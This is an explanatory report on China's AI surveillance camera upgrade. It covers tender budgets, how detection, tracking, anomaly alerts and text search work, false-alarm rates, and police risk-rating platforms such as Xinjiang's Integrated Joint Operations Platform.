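Olcott's 12 tenders would total at most about Rmb120 million, if each had a budget at the top of her range. Analysts told Olcott that the authorities had spent Rmb300 billion on hardware and installation for the first generation of the network. That figure covers the whole country over several years, while the tenders cover only 12 places, so the two totals can't be used to compare the new campaign with the old one.

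It is fairer to compare national totals. If each of China's roughly 2,800 counties, urban districts and other county-level units spent between Rmb1 million and Rmb10 million, the total would be about Rmb3 billion to Rmb28 billion, or between 1 and 9 per cent of the first generation's cost. The first generation cost an average of about Rmb107 million per county-level unit.

There are several reasons to distrust this estimate:

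- Olcott's 12 tenders are not a random sample. Places that bought nothing did not issue a tender for her to find, which makes the estimate too high.
- A district can have many buyers. Anting, Huating and Zhenxin are all in Jiading, and each issued its own tender in 2026, so one budget per district may be far too low.
- The upgrade may take years. A county that spends Rmb5 million in 2026 could spend the same again in 2027.
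- Nobody has published the working behind the Rmb300 billion, and Olcott does not name the analysts.

ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* cites a report that the central government gave Sharp Eyes projects Rmb3.1 billion between 2015 and the end of 2017. Under a national plan, 250 model cities were also expected to allocate Rmb10 billion to the programme from 2016 to 2020, an average of Rmb40 million each. Those amounts are a small part of the analysts' Rmb300 billion estimate. The difference may reflect local money, other programmes such as Skynet, or an overestimate. ChinaFile concluded that nobody could precisely reconstruct total spending, because so many offices were buying and the authorities were withholding so much information.

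Even with these problems, the 2026 upgrade seems likely to be much cheaper than the original network, at least so far. The national estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change that. Surveillance may still be improving just as much, because software can add a great deal to existing cameras for much less money than the first generation required for poles, cables and millions of cameras.

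### Why officials keep the old cameras

A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that some local authorities were reluctant to replace all their cameras because AI models could cost up to three times as much. If an ordinary camera costs Rmb700, like the one from Changzhou, a county replacing 10,000 cameras would pay Rmb7 million for ordinary models or up to Rmb21 million for AI models, plus the cost of installation labour.

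Many local governments are short of money, and some of Hikvision's public customers have delayed or missed payments on existing contracts. In 2024 the company announced it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, where the authorities have used surveillance extensively to control the Uyghur minority. One person with direct knowledge of the decision told Olcott that payment problems had triggered it.

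This claim is surprising because Xinjiang is one of the last places one would expect the state to leave surveillance bills unpaid. But it comes from a single anonymous source, and Hikvision had other reasons to leave, including the United States putting it on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its role in the region. Both explanations could be true, since companies are more willing to give up a contract that damages their reputation when the customer isn't paying.

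Some authorities have chosen a cheaper option, which is to keep their cameras and replace the servers that collect the video with "AI PCs", computers that can analyse it nearby. One new machine can add AI to several old cameras, and the authorities spend less on cloud computing because they send less work to distant data centres. However, the old cameras stay in use, and the new machines can't do much with video from a weather-damaged lens.

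Because Anting rents its network, the town doesn't have to pay the full price at once, and the supplier has to keep the equipment working to receive its quarterly payments. The supplier also takes on more of the risk that the town will pay late. After the problems Hikvision's customers have had, suppliers may be wary of renting to poorer places.

Another person familiar with Hikvision's business expected government spending to rise rapidly. That expectation is reasonable because old cameras are wearing out, the central government wants more AI, and buyers replacing broken cameras often choose newer models. Olcott also reports rapid growth at Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, which one source identified as Hikvision's supplier of AI chips. The company links that growth to the upgrade in its financial disclosures.

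The forecast comes from someone close to a company that would benefit if it came true, and it depends on customers who are already behind on their bills. Hikvision's sales to Chinese public bodies, together with how long those customers take to pay, would be a better test than its total revenue, which includes exports and sales to private businesses. If orders rise but unpaid bills rise faster, suppliers are financing the campaign, and they are unlikely to keep doing so for long.

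### How far procurement records can be trusted

Olcott's sample of 12 tenders is much smaller than earlier ones. ChinaFile had some 76,000 notices. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reported on more than 100,000 bidding documents, which New York Times journalists had spent over a year studying. The journalists found that the authorities were collecting far more personal data than outsiders had known, including from phones.

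A large sample of procurement notices can show the scale of surveillance buying and the variety of buyers, which twelve tenders cannot. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that the number of surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019. Some of that growth may have come from officials publishing more of their purchases, but it is unlikely that all of it did. As an example of the variety of buyers, ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes urban management officers, the unarmed and widely disliked officials who clear away street vendors, as regular participants in local surveillance.

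The large samples are old. According to The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon*, ChinaFile found its procurement notices by keyword, and its search stopped at May 2020, before the models in the current upgrade existed. No comparable count of tenders since 2024 appears to be public. We therefore have good evidence of how widely the first generation spread, but only a handful of examples of what is replacing it.

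Olcott could interview people who knew the contracts, while ChinaFile says in its account of its methods that it could not do first-hand reporting in China. Tenders don't usually mention late payments or distrust of expensive cameras, and nearly all of Olcott's reporting on them comes from interviews. But most of her sources were anonymous people in the industry, who may have seen more of Hikvision's customers than of other companies' customers.

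Keyword searches also miss abbreviated terms, which matters to anyone repeating ChinaFile's study. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau often replaces sensitive words with initials in its City's Eye specification, so a search for the full Chinese words would miss many of the most interesting passages. "JK" almost certainly stands for *jiankong* (monitoring) and "RL" for *renlian* (face), while "ZDRY" probably means "key persons". The authorities can also choose not to publish a purchase, and are most likely to withhold politically sensitive ones.

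A public tender is good evidence that an office wanted something and had permission to spend up to a certain amount. Under the rules for Anting's tender, the process fails if fewer than three qualified companies bid. A company that bids below 45 per cent of the maximum price must explain how it can do the work for that amount, and it can still win if its explanation is good enough, so the final price may be much lower than the budget. A signed contract such as Changzhou's is better evidence because it includes a seller, a price and a list of models, but it doesn't prove that anyone installed the equipment.

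Outsiders can't easily check whether a system has been installed, because an old camera looks the same after it is connected to a new AI server.

Official acceptance of a project does not mean that its AI works. In January 2026 the Shangjie District Public Security Bureau (2026), in Zhengzhou, sought a supplier for a project that included Sharp Eyes, related software and three years of maintenance. The supplier would have 180 days to build it, and the police would accept it once 100 per cent of the video was online. They also wanted at least two permanent repair staff and most faults fixed within four hours. These are sensible conditions for keeping a network running, but a camera can be online while its software misinterprets what it records.

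The Shanghai police's City's Eye specification sets accuracy standards for a watch list of around ten million faces. The software may miss no more than 0.1 per cent of the people on the list and raise false alarms for no more than 0.01 per cent of those who aren't on it. Software that met these demanding requirements would still make many mistakes. Another part of the system has to compare at least 80 million records a day with a list that is probably of key persons. If nearly all of those records belonged to people not on the list, and the same limit applied to each comparison, the software could raise up to 8,000 false alarms a day and still meet the standard. The real number might be much lower, because the same person often appears in many records and software can combine repeated alarms.

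Officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate what the software can do because, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute study points out, each wants to look advanced and in step with national priorities. Neither has much reason to complain later if the software does something simpler.

In the same specification, Shanghai's police wrote that the Ministry of Public Security had told local forces in 2020 to connect to its national system for recognising people who are probably key persons. The document is undated, but it cites a technical standard from 2022, so the police must have written it at least two years after that order. They admitted that Shanghai still had not built the necessary equipment on the police information network and needed it urgently. This admission deserves more trust than a flattering claim would, because the police had little to gain by inventing it. Shanghai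 is one of the richest cities in China and had been advertising a "Public Security Brain" since 2019.

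## How the upgraded cameras and software work

An "intelligent video analysis system" like the one Yaodu wanted consists of several programs that run one after another. The first finds people and vehicles in the picture, the next follows them from frame to frame, and others describe them or score what they are doing. The police usually get only an alert or a page of search results. Hikvision does not appear to have published the full design of its police systems, but its product documents, a Shanghai police specification and academic research cover most of the steps.

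### From the lens to the police

Suppose a camera overlooks a bridge at night, and a man stops at the railing.

The camera's sensor turns light into raw electrical values, typically 25 or 30 times a second. A processor corrects the brightness and colour and removes noise, the random speckle in dark pictures. Older noise-removal methods also blur fine detail and smear moving objects, so some manufacturers now use small neural networks instead. All the later programs depend on the processed picture. Hikvision, which sells high-resolution cameras, describes the detail they provide as "essential" for accurate identification.

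A detector then draws a box around each person and vehicle and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes in successive frames by their position and appearance. After 20 seconds at 25 frames a second, the software has about 500 boxes around the man on the bridge, which the tracker groups as one person. Without the tracker, the system would count the same passer-by repeatedly. In the City's Eye specification, Shanghai's police allow no more than 2.2 per cent of the faces captured from video to be repeats.

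Other programs classify what is in each box. Datong's cameras, for example, can label gender, posture and clothing. If the face is visible, the software may turn it into a list of numbers to compare with a watch list. Shanghai's police want this comparison to work on faces with only ten pixels between the eyes. Their software also has to score each face for sharpness, lighting and angle, and store low-quality pictures separately.

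The software assesses behaviour from a person's tracked movements. For example, staying within two metres of a railing for three minutes may be enough to pass the threshold for an alert. An officer then receives a picture with a time and place, decides whether it looks serious, and may send a patrol.

Experts told Olcott that analysing video at the camera alerts the authorities sooner. Shanghai's specification requires the software to raise an alarm within a tenth of a second for a face on a watch list of about ten million. But saving a few seconds of computing makes little difference to a man at a bridge railing if the nearest patrol is ten minutes away.

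### Edge processing and its chips

Edge processing means analysing video in the camera or on a nearby server instead of in a central data centre. The first-generation network mostly sent its video to the centre, which becomes expensive as the number of cameras grows.

City's Eye must take in pictures from at least 40,000 points that capture faces and another 40,000 that capture vehicles, but the police asked for only enough central equipment to analyse 500 full video streams. Most of the initial analysis therefore has to happen in the cameras or in district systems.

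Sending results also takes much less capacity than sending video. One high-definition stream in the specification uses four megabits, or half a megabyte, a second. The numbers that describe one face take up about a kilobyte. At its busiest, the system must accept 4,000 faces a second, or roughly four megabytes, the same as eight video streams.

Cameras that use edge processing still send information to a central system, which is needed to follow someone across a city because a single camera has no record of where a person went after leaving its view. City's Eye must group face pictures from many cameras into one file per person, and must open a new file within ten seconds of receiving an unfamiliar face. Edge processing reduces the data sent about each person, which makes it practical for the central system to collect data on many more people.

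A modern camera chip has three main parts. An image signal processor cleans up the picture, an encoder compresses the video, and a neural processing unit performs the huge number of simple calculations that AI models need. These chips can be very cheap. Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics sold its chips for security cameras and recorders at an average of about Rmb11 each in the first half of 2025.

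The cheap chips also have little computing power. One Fullhan camera chip can perform half a trillion AI operations a second, enough to detect people and faces. Shanghai's specification requires at least 40 trillion a second, 80 times as many, from each accelerator in some of its servers. A large model that runs easily on a server will not fit in a camera with a chip like Fullhan's.

Manufacturers get around this partly by shrinking the models. Hikvision's *Livre blanc sur la technologie*, a French-language white paper on the company's text search, describes "distilling" its large Guanlan model for use on small devices. Engineers do this by training a small model to reproduce the large one's answers. The small model is faster and cheaper to run but usually somewhat less accurate, particularly on unusual cases.

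Fullhan's disclosures support the claim by Olcott's source that the company supplies Hikvision. In 2024 two-thirds of Fullhan's revenue came from one unnamed customer, a video security company based in Hangzhou and listed in Shenzhen. Gong Hongjia, an early investor in Hikvision, owns about a tenth of that customer, so it is almost certainly Hikvision.

According to Fullhan's half-year report for 2026, revenue rose 113 per cent to Rmb1.46 billion, and net profit rose from Rmb23 million to Rmb350 million. Some of this was a recovery, since revenue had fallen by about 14 per cent in the first half of 2025. The figures fit a surge in demand for AI cameras, but Fullhan also makes chips for home cameras, cars and smart glasses, and the figures don't show how much of the growth came from the police.

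### Adding AI to old cameras

With the cheaper "AI PC" route, an old camera sends ordinary compressed video to a nearby machine, which decodes it and detects, tracks and classifies what appears in it. Hikvision sells similar equipment as network video recorders, which store the footage from a group of cameras, and as larger servers.

According to Hikvision's *AcuSeek NVRs for AI Video Search*, one mid-range recorder can search video from up to 64 cameras that have their own AI, but only 32 that don't. Presumably, the recorder has to do work for those 32 that an AI camera would already have done. The largest server can handle 256 cameras of either kind, and a customer can link five servers together.

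On these figures, one large server could cover all 175 of Yaodu's cameras. If the cameras had no AI of their own, the town would need six of the mid-range recorders. A small town can therefore add AI without a data centre, though it is not known whether Yaodu bought any such equipment.

Olcott reports that over the past two years Hikvision and Huawei have released products with built-in computer vision and large language models. According to Hikvision's documents, text search runs mainly on the recorder or server. The "AI camera" itself may only detect people and vehicles and send those detections on.

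### How behaviour alerts work

The four kinds of alert that Olcott lists vary a great deal in difficulty. Hikvision's exact methods aren't public, but engineers commonly build such alerts as follows:

- **Unauthorised entry.** An operator draws a line or an area on the camera picture, and the software sends an alert when a tracked person crosses it.
- **Crowds forming.** The software counts the people in an area and checks whether the number is above a limit or rising quickly.
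- **Lingering by a bridge.** It measures how long the same person stays near the railing.
- **Erratic driving.** It compares a vehicle's path and speed with the lane markings and the rest of the traffic.

The first three can be simple rules on top of detection and tracking. They don't require the software to understand what anyone is doing. At the bridge, the police want to know whether a man intends to jump, but the software measures only where he is standing and for how long. Someone waiting for a friend can produce the same measurements.

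Rules for detecting a fight or a robbery are much harder to write, so engineers train a model on examples. Ideally, people would mark the exact start and end of every incident, but doing this for thousands of videos is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use weak supervision, in which people label each whole video only as normal or abnormal.

A common technique for learning from such labels is multiple instance learning. It divides each video into short clips, and the model gives every clip a score from 0 to 1. An abnormal video should contain at least one clip with a high score, and a normal video should contain none. For each pair of videos, one abnormal and one normal, training tries to reduce this penalty:

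penalty = max(0, 1 − highest score in the abnormal video + highest score in the normal video)

If the highest score is 0.9 in the abnormal video and 0.2 in the normal one, the penalty is 0.3. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.9, and the training changes the model more. After many pairs, the model gives high scores to the moments that set abnormal videos apart, but those moments may not show the abnormal event. If most of the abnormal videos came from dark streets, the model may partly learn to give darkness a high score.

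Vision-language models, which relate images to text, can be used without this training. The operator describes the behaviour in words and asks the model whether it appears in the clip. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) tested small models of this type. The basic prompt was an instruction to answer 1 if a video showed "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and 0 otherwise.

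That wording treats three different things as one. A man dancing alone in a square is behaving unusually but committing no crime, and the model's answer depends on what it has learned to associate with "deviant". Police could replace the prompt with a narrower one in a minute. This flexibility also means police can change what counts as suspicious without a new purchase or public notice.

Running a large model on every second of video would take a lot of computing power. *Cerberus* (2025) proposes a cascade of vision-language models for detecting anomalies in real time. In a cascade, a fast program examines all the video and passes only some clips to a slower, more accurate one. The slower model can reject false alarms but can't recover an incident that the fast program discarded.

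### Thresholds and workload

Whichever method produces the score, someone has to set the threshold. As in facial recognition, a lower threshold catches more real incidents but creates more false alarms.

If a town had 175 cameras, as Yaodu does, and each filmed 1,000 passers-by a day, the software would assess 175,000 people. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, the police would get 175 false alerts a day, or about one every eight minutes.

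The table adds ten real incidents a day and shows what might happen at three thresholds. All the rates are invented.

| Threshold | Real incidents caught | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Time to check them, at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 of 10 | 0.01% | About 18 | 35 minutes |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 0.1% | 175 | Nearly 6 hours |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 1% | 1,750 | 58 hours |

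At the medium threshold, fewer than one alert in 20 is real, but one officer could just about check them all in a shift. Lowering the threshold catches one more incident but requires seven more people. A town that can't spare them will probably raise the threshold again or let officers ignore most of the alerts. Either way, police will again miss some of the incidents the software was supposed to catch.

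These calculations assume that the software makes one decision per passer-by, but many systems make one per clip. Dividing video into ten-second clips produces 8,640 clips a day per camera, or about 1.5 million from 175 cameras. At the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, the system would raise about 1,500 false alerts a day. A buyer can learn very little from a promise of "99.9 per cent accuracy" unless the seller explains what the percentage counts.

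False alarms also tend to come from a few cameras. A camera beside a popular fishing spot may produce more alerts for lingering than all the town's other cameras combined. Operators can give that camera its own threshold or switch the function off, but they have to do this for each location and again when conditions change.

### Searching footage with words

Text search is probably the clearest improvement over the first-generation system. An officer types a description, such as Olcott's example of "a woman wearing a red hat", and the system retrieves matching footage without needing a reference image.

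The old image search was often fast. In City's Eye, for example, one server has to search a billion stored sets of facial features in seconds. The software turns the officer's photograph into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and looks for stored vectors close to it. For searches without a photograph, some systems offered fixed categories, such as vehicle type, which helped only if engineers had included the right one.

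The newer systems convert words into the same kind of vector. Hikvision describes training a model on huge numbers of images paired with descriptions, such as a photograph captioned "a dog in the snow". The model's image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for the description. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Eventually the words "red hat" produce a vector close to those of pictures containing red hats.

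The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image vector v and a text vector t, the formula is:

similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

The top line multiplies each number in v by the corresponding number in t and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter. The answer is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

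Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query "a woman wearing a red hat" becomes the vector (0.6, 0.8), and two pictures have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three vectors have a length of 1. The first picture's similarity to the query is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the software ranks the first picture higher.

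Hikvision's white paper adds a threshold of 0.85, so the second picture would not appear. Without a threshold, the software would always return the closest pictures, even if no woman in a red hat had passed all day. The 0.85 figure makes sense only for Hikvision's own scores. In CLIP, an open model that OpenAI released in 2021, a picture and its correct caption typically score nearer 0.3.

As video arrives, the device detects people and objects and stores a compact vector for each. When an officer types a query, the device only has to convert the words into a vector and compare it with the stored ones, which Hikvision says takes less than a second. A second stage then checks the results against older vectors, using times, places and other cameras.

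Hikvision launched its first recorder of this kind internationally in June 2025 (Hikvision, 2025). In September, it added the search to two of its software platforms, one of which also accepts spoken queries (Hikvision, 2025). Checking 20 pictures is far quicker than watching 20 hours of video, but an officer still has to confirm that the results show the right person. An executive therefore exaggerated in telling Olcott that the police "no longer have to manually review footage". In Hangzhou, where Hikvision is based and the police have already replaced their intermediate servers, industry executives said the upgrade had an immediate effect and saved "a lot of time".

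The same model can also raise alarms. Hikvision lists people, vehicles, objects, events and places as possible triggers. An officer could therefore describe what to look for once, and the system would report each new match as it appeared. Adding a new type of alert to older systems often required engineers to collect examples and train another model, but it may now take only a one-sentence description of, for example, a missing child or a person holding a banner.

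According to the white paper, Hikvision blocks some searches, including those with discriminatory terms, and keeps a log of every query on the device. The paper refers to European and Californian privacy law and is evidently meant for customers abroad. It does not show that Chinese police face the same restrictions, or who would check the log if they did.

### What tests of text search have found

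Academic researchers test person search by giving a model a written description and a collection of pictures, and asking it to find the person described. "Rank-1" is the share of searches in which the first result is correct. *ROGLE* (2026) reports these scores on three standard test sets:

| Test set | Contents | First result correct |
|---|---|---|
| CUHK-PEDES | 3,074 test pictures of 1,000 people | 76.93% |
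| ICFG-PEDES | 19,848 test pictures of 1,000 people | 66.97% |
| RSTPReid | Five pictures of each person, from a network of 15 cameras | 65.20% |

The details of the test sets come from *Text-based Aerial-Ground Person Retrieval* (2025) and *LightAIR* (2026).

Even in laboratory tests, the first result of a text search is wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. In *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026), the baseline model put the right person first in 76.90 per cent of searches on CUHK-PEDES, in the top five in 90.75 per cent and in the top ten in 94.33 per cent. The paper's new method improved the first figure by about one percentage point. At this level of accuracy, text search works well for giving an officer a shortlist but poorly for deciding automatically whom to stop.

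Finding someone in a city is harder than in these tests. The imaginary town's cameras film 175,000 passers-by a day, about 57 times the number of pictures in the CUHK-PEDES test. The tests always include a picture of the person described, but someone the police describe may never have passed a camera. The test descriptions are also unusually detailed, averaging 37 words in ICFG-PEDES and almost 81 in a newer set, UFine6926. A six-word description such as "a woman wearing a red hat" might fit dozens of women.

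In other respects, police searches are easier than the tests. An officer who wants to see every woman in a red hat doesn't need the software to pick out a particular one. Officers can also limit a search by time and place. If ten cameras near a station each filmed 1,000 passers-by a day, together they would film only about 400 people in an average hour, fewer than half as many as in the CUHK-PEDES or ICFG-PEDES test.

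Differences in wording also cause errors, since one witness may describe a "red hat" and another may call the same item a "maroon cap". *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (2026) proposes rewording the descriptions to make searches less dependent on such choices.

Manufacturers provide much less evidence. Hikvision claims high precision in its white paper but gives no error rate. In *Product testing*, the trade magazine *a&s China* reported that the recorder returned relevant results within seconds for queries such as "white van" and "puppy". The magazine measured a recording gap of less than a second after it disconnected a hard disk, but it did not count incorrect search results.

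### Why anomaly scores can mislead

Research on abnormal behaviour often uses a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal clip a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. With an AUC of 0.98, on average 2 per cent of normal clips score higher than an abnormal one. In a test with 1,000 normal clips, that is 20 clips. But 175 cameras produce about 1.5 million ten-second clips a day, so around 30,000 normal clips would typically score higher than a real incident. The police can't check them all, so they would have to raise the alert threshold and would miss the incident.

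*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) addresses this problem by making models give a yes-or-no answer about real surveillance footage, instead of only ranking clips by how abnormal they look. This is closer to police work, in which an alert either goes out or doesn't. The benchmark of compact models also measures the false-positive rate. A county buying cameras would find such figures far more useful than an AUC, but no error rates for Hikvision's behaviour alerts on Chinese streets appear to be public.

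### Where accuracy drops

Rain, fog, glare, darkness and a dirty or damaged lens all remove detail from the picture. Better processing can make a dark image clearer, but it can't reliably restore a face or number plate that the sensor never captured.

Shanghai's police set lower accuracy standards for recognising people who cover their faces. The specification allows the software to miss 0.5 per cent of people on a watch list if they wear masks, five times the usual limit, and to raise ten times as many false alarms, even though the masked test uses a watch list about a tenth of the usual size.

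Crowds cause a different problem because people block the camera's view of one another. A detector may put one box around two people, and a tracker may swap their identities when their paths cross. The software could then add one man's time on the bridge to another's, or restart its count for a man who steps out from behind a group. These errors are most likely in the densely populated areas where officials began the upgrade.

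Rival manufacturers have similar difficulties. *Similarity Search* (2026), from the South Korean company Hanwha Vision, advertises "persistent tracking across expansive security networks" but also includes sections on the system's constraints, the best installation conditions and performance limits.

Unusual but harmless behaviour may be the hardest problem, because a clearer picture doesn't solve it. Running is normal in a park but alarming in a bank. A crowd of parents outside a school is normal at four in the afternoon, but a crowd there at midnight might worry the police. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) is one attempt to give models more of this context. But the relevant context is often not in the video, such as the fact that a man standing on a bridge has arranged to meet his sister there.

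Vision-language models can also hallucinate, or describe something that isn't in the picture. *VESSI* (2026), a system for supporting surveillance and investigations, draws partly on research into measuring and detecting such errors. A false description is particularly risky if an officer reads the summary without watching the clip.

### Fires, floods and lost suitcases

Many uses of this technology are harmless or clearly beneficial. The fire, flood and road-safety tasks that Olcott reports are also easier than judging intentions, because smoke and rising water are visible and an officer can usually confirm them from a single picture.

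Hikvision's white paper focuses on everyday problems, such as finding a lost suitcase, a missing wheelchair or a patient who has wandered off in a hospital gown. It also suggests searching for "person smoking" to punish people who break a smoking ban. Shen Hanwen (2024), of the People's Public Security University, writes that video surveillance has moved from "visible" and "clear" to "understandable". His proposed uses include finding missing people, protecting children and preventing extreme acts by individuals in a community. Preventing such acts requires judging what someone may do next.

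Hikvision told Olcott that its products "record the objective, real world" and make routine work more efficient by reducing manual review. That description is fair for recording and most text searches, but it fits behaviour alerts less well because a person has to decide how many minutes on a bridge count as lingering and how many people count as a crowd.

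## How police systems rate people as risks

The tenders that Olcott reviewed are mostly for cameras, which assess what is happening in a scene. To rate a person, the police need records from many sources linked to one name. The evidence about ratings therefore comes mainly from leaked software and documents, contracts, police announcements, a trade show and patents. It ranges from a platform that helped send people to detention camps to patented inventions that may never be used.

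### From records to a rating

The police first have to work out which records belong to the same person. This is fairly easy in China because, as Vivian Wang reports, people must use their national identity cards to buy everything from SIM cards to tickets for stand-up comedy. The identity number can link a train ticket, a hotel stay, a phone and an old police file. A parcel may carry only a phone number, but the police can trace that number to the identity card. Grid workers can add information that machines don't record, such as a feud between neighbours.

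Software then applies rules or a model to the combined record. Officials write the rules, for example by giving points for a previous conviction. A model needs many past cases, from which it calculates how much weight to give each factor. If the result passes a threshold, the software alerts an officer.

In a hypothetical scoring system with a threshold of 15, police give a man ten points for petitioning the provincial government two years ago, five for booking a hotel room near his local station, and five for having a train ticket to Beijing for the next morning. Neither booking is unusual, but his total of 20 could lead police to send an officer to wait for him on the platform. The actual police system in Hunan already combined hotel, train and phone records.

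According to NetAskari, an officer with a login and the right permissions could search that system without a court order. Its overview screen showed how many former convicts, drug users and members of ethnic minorities lived in the officer's area.

Local police also buy the computers needed to combine records. Zhongdian Hongxin, which had won Changzhou's camera contract, agreed in a 2024 contract to supply police in the city's Jintan district with six servers for analysing big data, three for searching it and two for collecting it. The police also wanted more storage for fraud data and for data from WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It is unclear from the equipment list how the police obtain the social media data or whether they use it to rate anyone.

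Much of this work concerns ordinary crime. Under a contract running from March 2026 to March 2027, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau is paying Rmb1,188,900 for data analysis to trace telecom fraud. Tracing the people behind a known fraud is much easier than finding someone who may commit a crime next year, because the police start with a victim, a phone number and a payment.

Errors in the data can make a rating wrong before any rule or model is applied. According to NetAskari, poor data entry was one of the older systems' main weaknesses, because many local officers lacked the training to do it properly. One wrong digit in an identity number could put a conviction on the wrong person's record, and the error would carry over into every system that used that record.

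### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The best-documented rating system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Police in Xinjiang used it to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation during the mass detentions that began in late 2016.

Human Rights Watch based *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) on a copy of the platform's mobile app, which it hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer. The platform drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity use and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Officials visiting homes used the app to add details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour.

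The platform sent officers "investigative missions". Each mission gave an officer a person's name, identity number and phone number, and a reason for suspicion. The officer questioned the person and reported back through the app. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention and classed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. It also prompted officers to investigate people who used more electricity than normal or had been abroad "for too long".

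According to Human Rights Watch, many of the platform's functions looked like plain if-then rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. The police evidently did not need advanced AI to flag people on a huge scale, though Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have contained more advanced models.

An Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), reports that administrators often gave people 100-point scores and sorted them into high, medium and low risk. They deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

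A secret bulletin obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) gives the results for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Police sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that police put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and had not yet dealt with 5,508. Some of the people flagged had died, and others were using their identity cards.

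By then, the police had detained or put under surveillance roughly 18,500 people, and nearly nine in ten of them were in a camp or under arrest. Officials checked people after the platform flagged them, but evidently cleared very few.

The Chinese government told the Guardian, ICIJ's partner, that the documents were "pure fabrication" and that the camps were vocational training centres. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, judged them "very authentic". The documents are also consistent with a separate leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses. Families abroad recognised 18 of the names.

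One woman on the Aksu list had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, which the platform flagged as "links to sensitive countries". When Human Rights Watch called the number, the woman's sister answered. Other people were on the list for studying the Quran, repeatedly switching off their phones, or being "generally untrustworthy".

The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not accuse anyone in this group of committing, inciting or planning violence. They detained about four in five of the group because of a relative, and most of the rest for downloading or sharing banned material.

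The platform also had technical faults. Kang reports that engineers at Landasoft, a company that supplied its software, rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could be released. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that the cameras often misidentified people. Fixing these faults would have helped some people, but not the woman whose sister had called her, because in her case the software worked as intended.

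Officers had little freedom to disagree with the platform. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers learned that "computers cannot lie". When the platform flagged a pharmacist named Parida Qabylqai for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss first assumed it was a mistake. Then he found her name on the platform and told her that she would end up in the camps, which she did.

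Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2019, and policing in Xinjiang is not typical of China. The region recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts for the campaign, giving it far more capacity to follow up than an ordinary county has. But the state-owned company behind the Xinjiang platform also built a version in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about Rmb281 million, according to a January 2020 procurement document that Human Rights Watch found. The price is 28 times the largest budget in Olcott's sample. It is unclear how Yinchuan's police use the platform.

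### Contracts in Dongguan and the south-west

Police and local governments outside Xinjiang have since bought similar analysis. In 2024 SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company, won a $2 million deal to help Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, build profiles of mobile phone users. According to Vivian Wang, the profiles draw on people's movements, deliveries and contact book entries. The company also won a $200,000 contract to give a county government in the south-west a platform that analyses the places people often visit and their patterns of activity.

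Dongguan's deal is larger than any of the camera budgets Olcott examined, while the county's is close to the lower end of her range. So a poor county can probably afford some analysis of people's movements as well as a few hundred cameras.

Neither description mentions a risk score. A profile that shows where someone sleeps, works and collects parcels could help the police find a fraudster or learn whom an activist meets. The police could later add a rule that turns the profile into a rating.

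SDIC Intelligence was among the companies at the 2025 police-technology conference in Beijing. The chief executive of another company suggested that its software could help police understand a person's habits, connections and even state of mind from data on their medical history, online shopping, dealings with neighbours and smart home appliances. A third company offered electricity meters that would report abnormal use in rented homes. Xinjiang's platform had flagged high electricity use years earlier.

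Vivian Wang found it hard to tell which products worked and which the companies were exaggerating to win contracts. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told her the technology does not have to be very accurate, because people who believe the state is watching will hesitate to do anything it dislikes. That may well be true of someone considering a protest, but it is much less help to a police chief trying to find a future attacker.

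### DeepSeek in police platforms

In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, police bureaus across the country began announcing that they had adopted it. Ryan and colleagues report that the announcements often mention using it for risk evaluation and prediction, directing officers and analysing data. Hangzhou added the model to its City Brain, a management system like Pudong's, to help process data.

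The police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, gave more detail than most. They said their platform could use camera feeds, sensors and other data to "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" and help decide where to send officers. Tracking people the police already suspect is different from predicting who will become a suspect.

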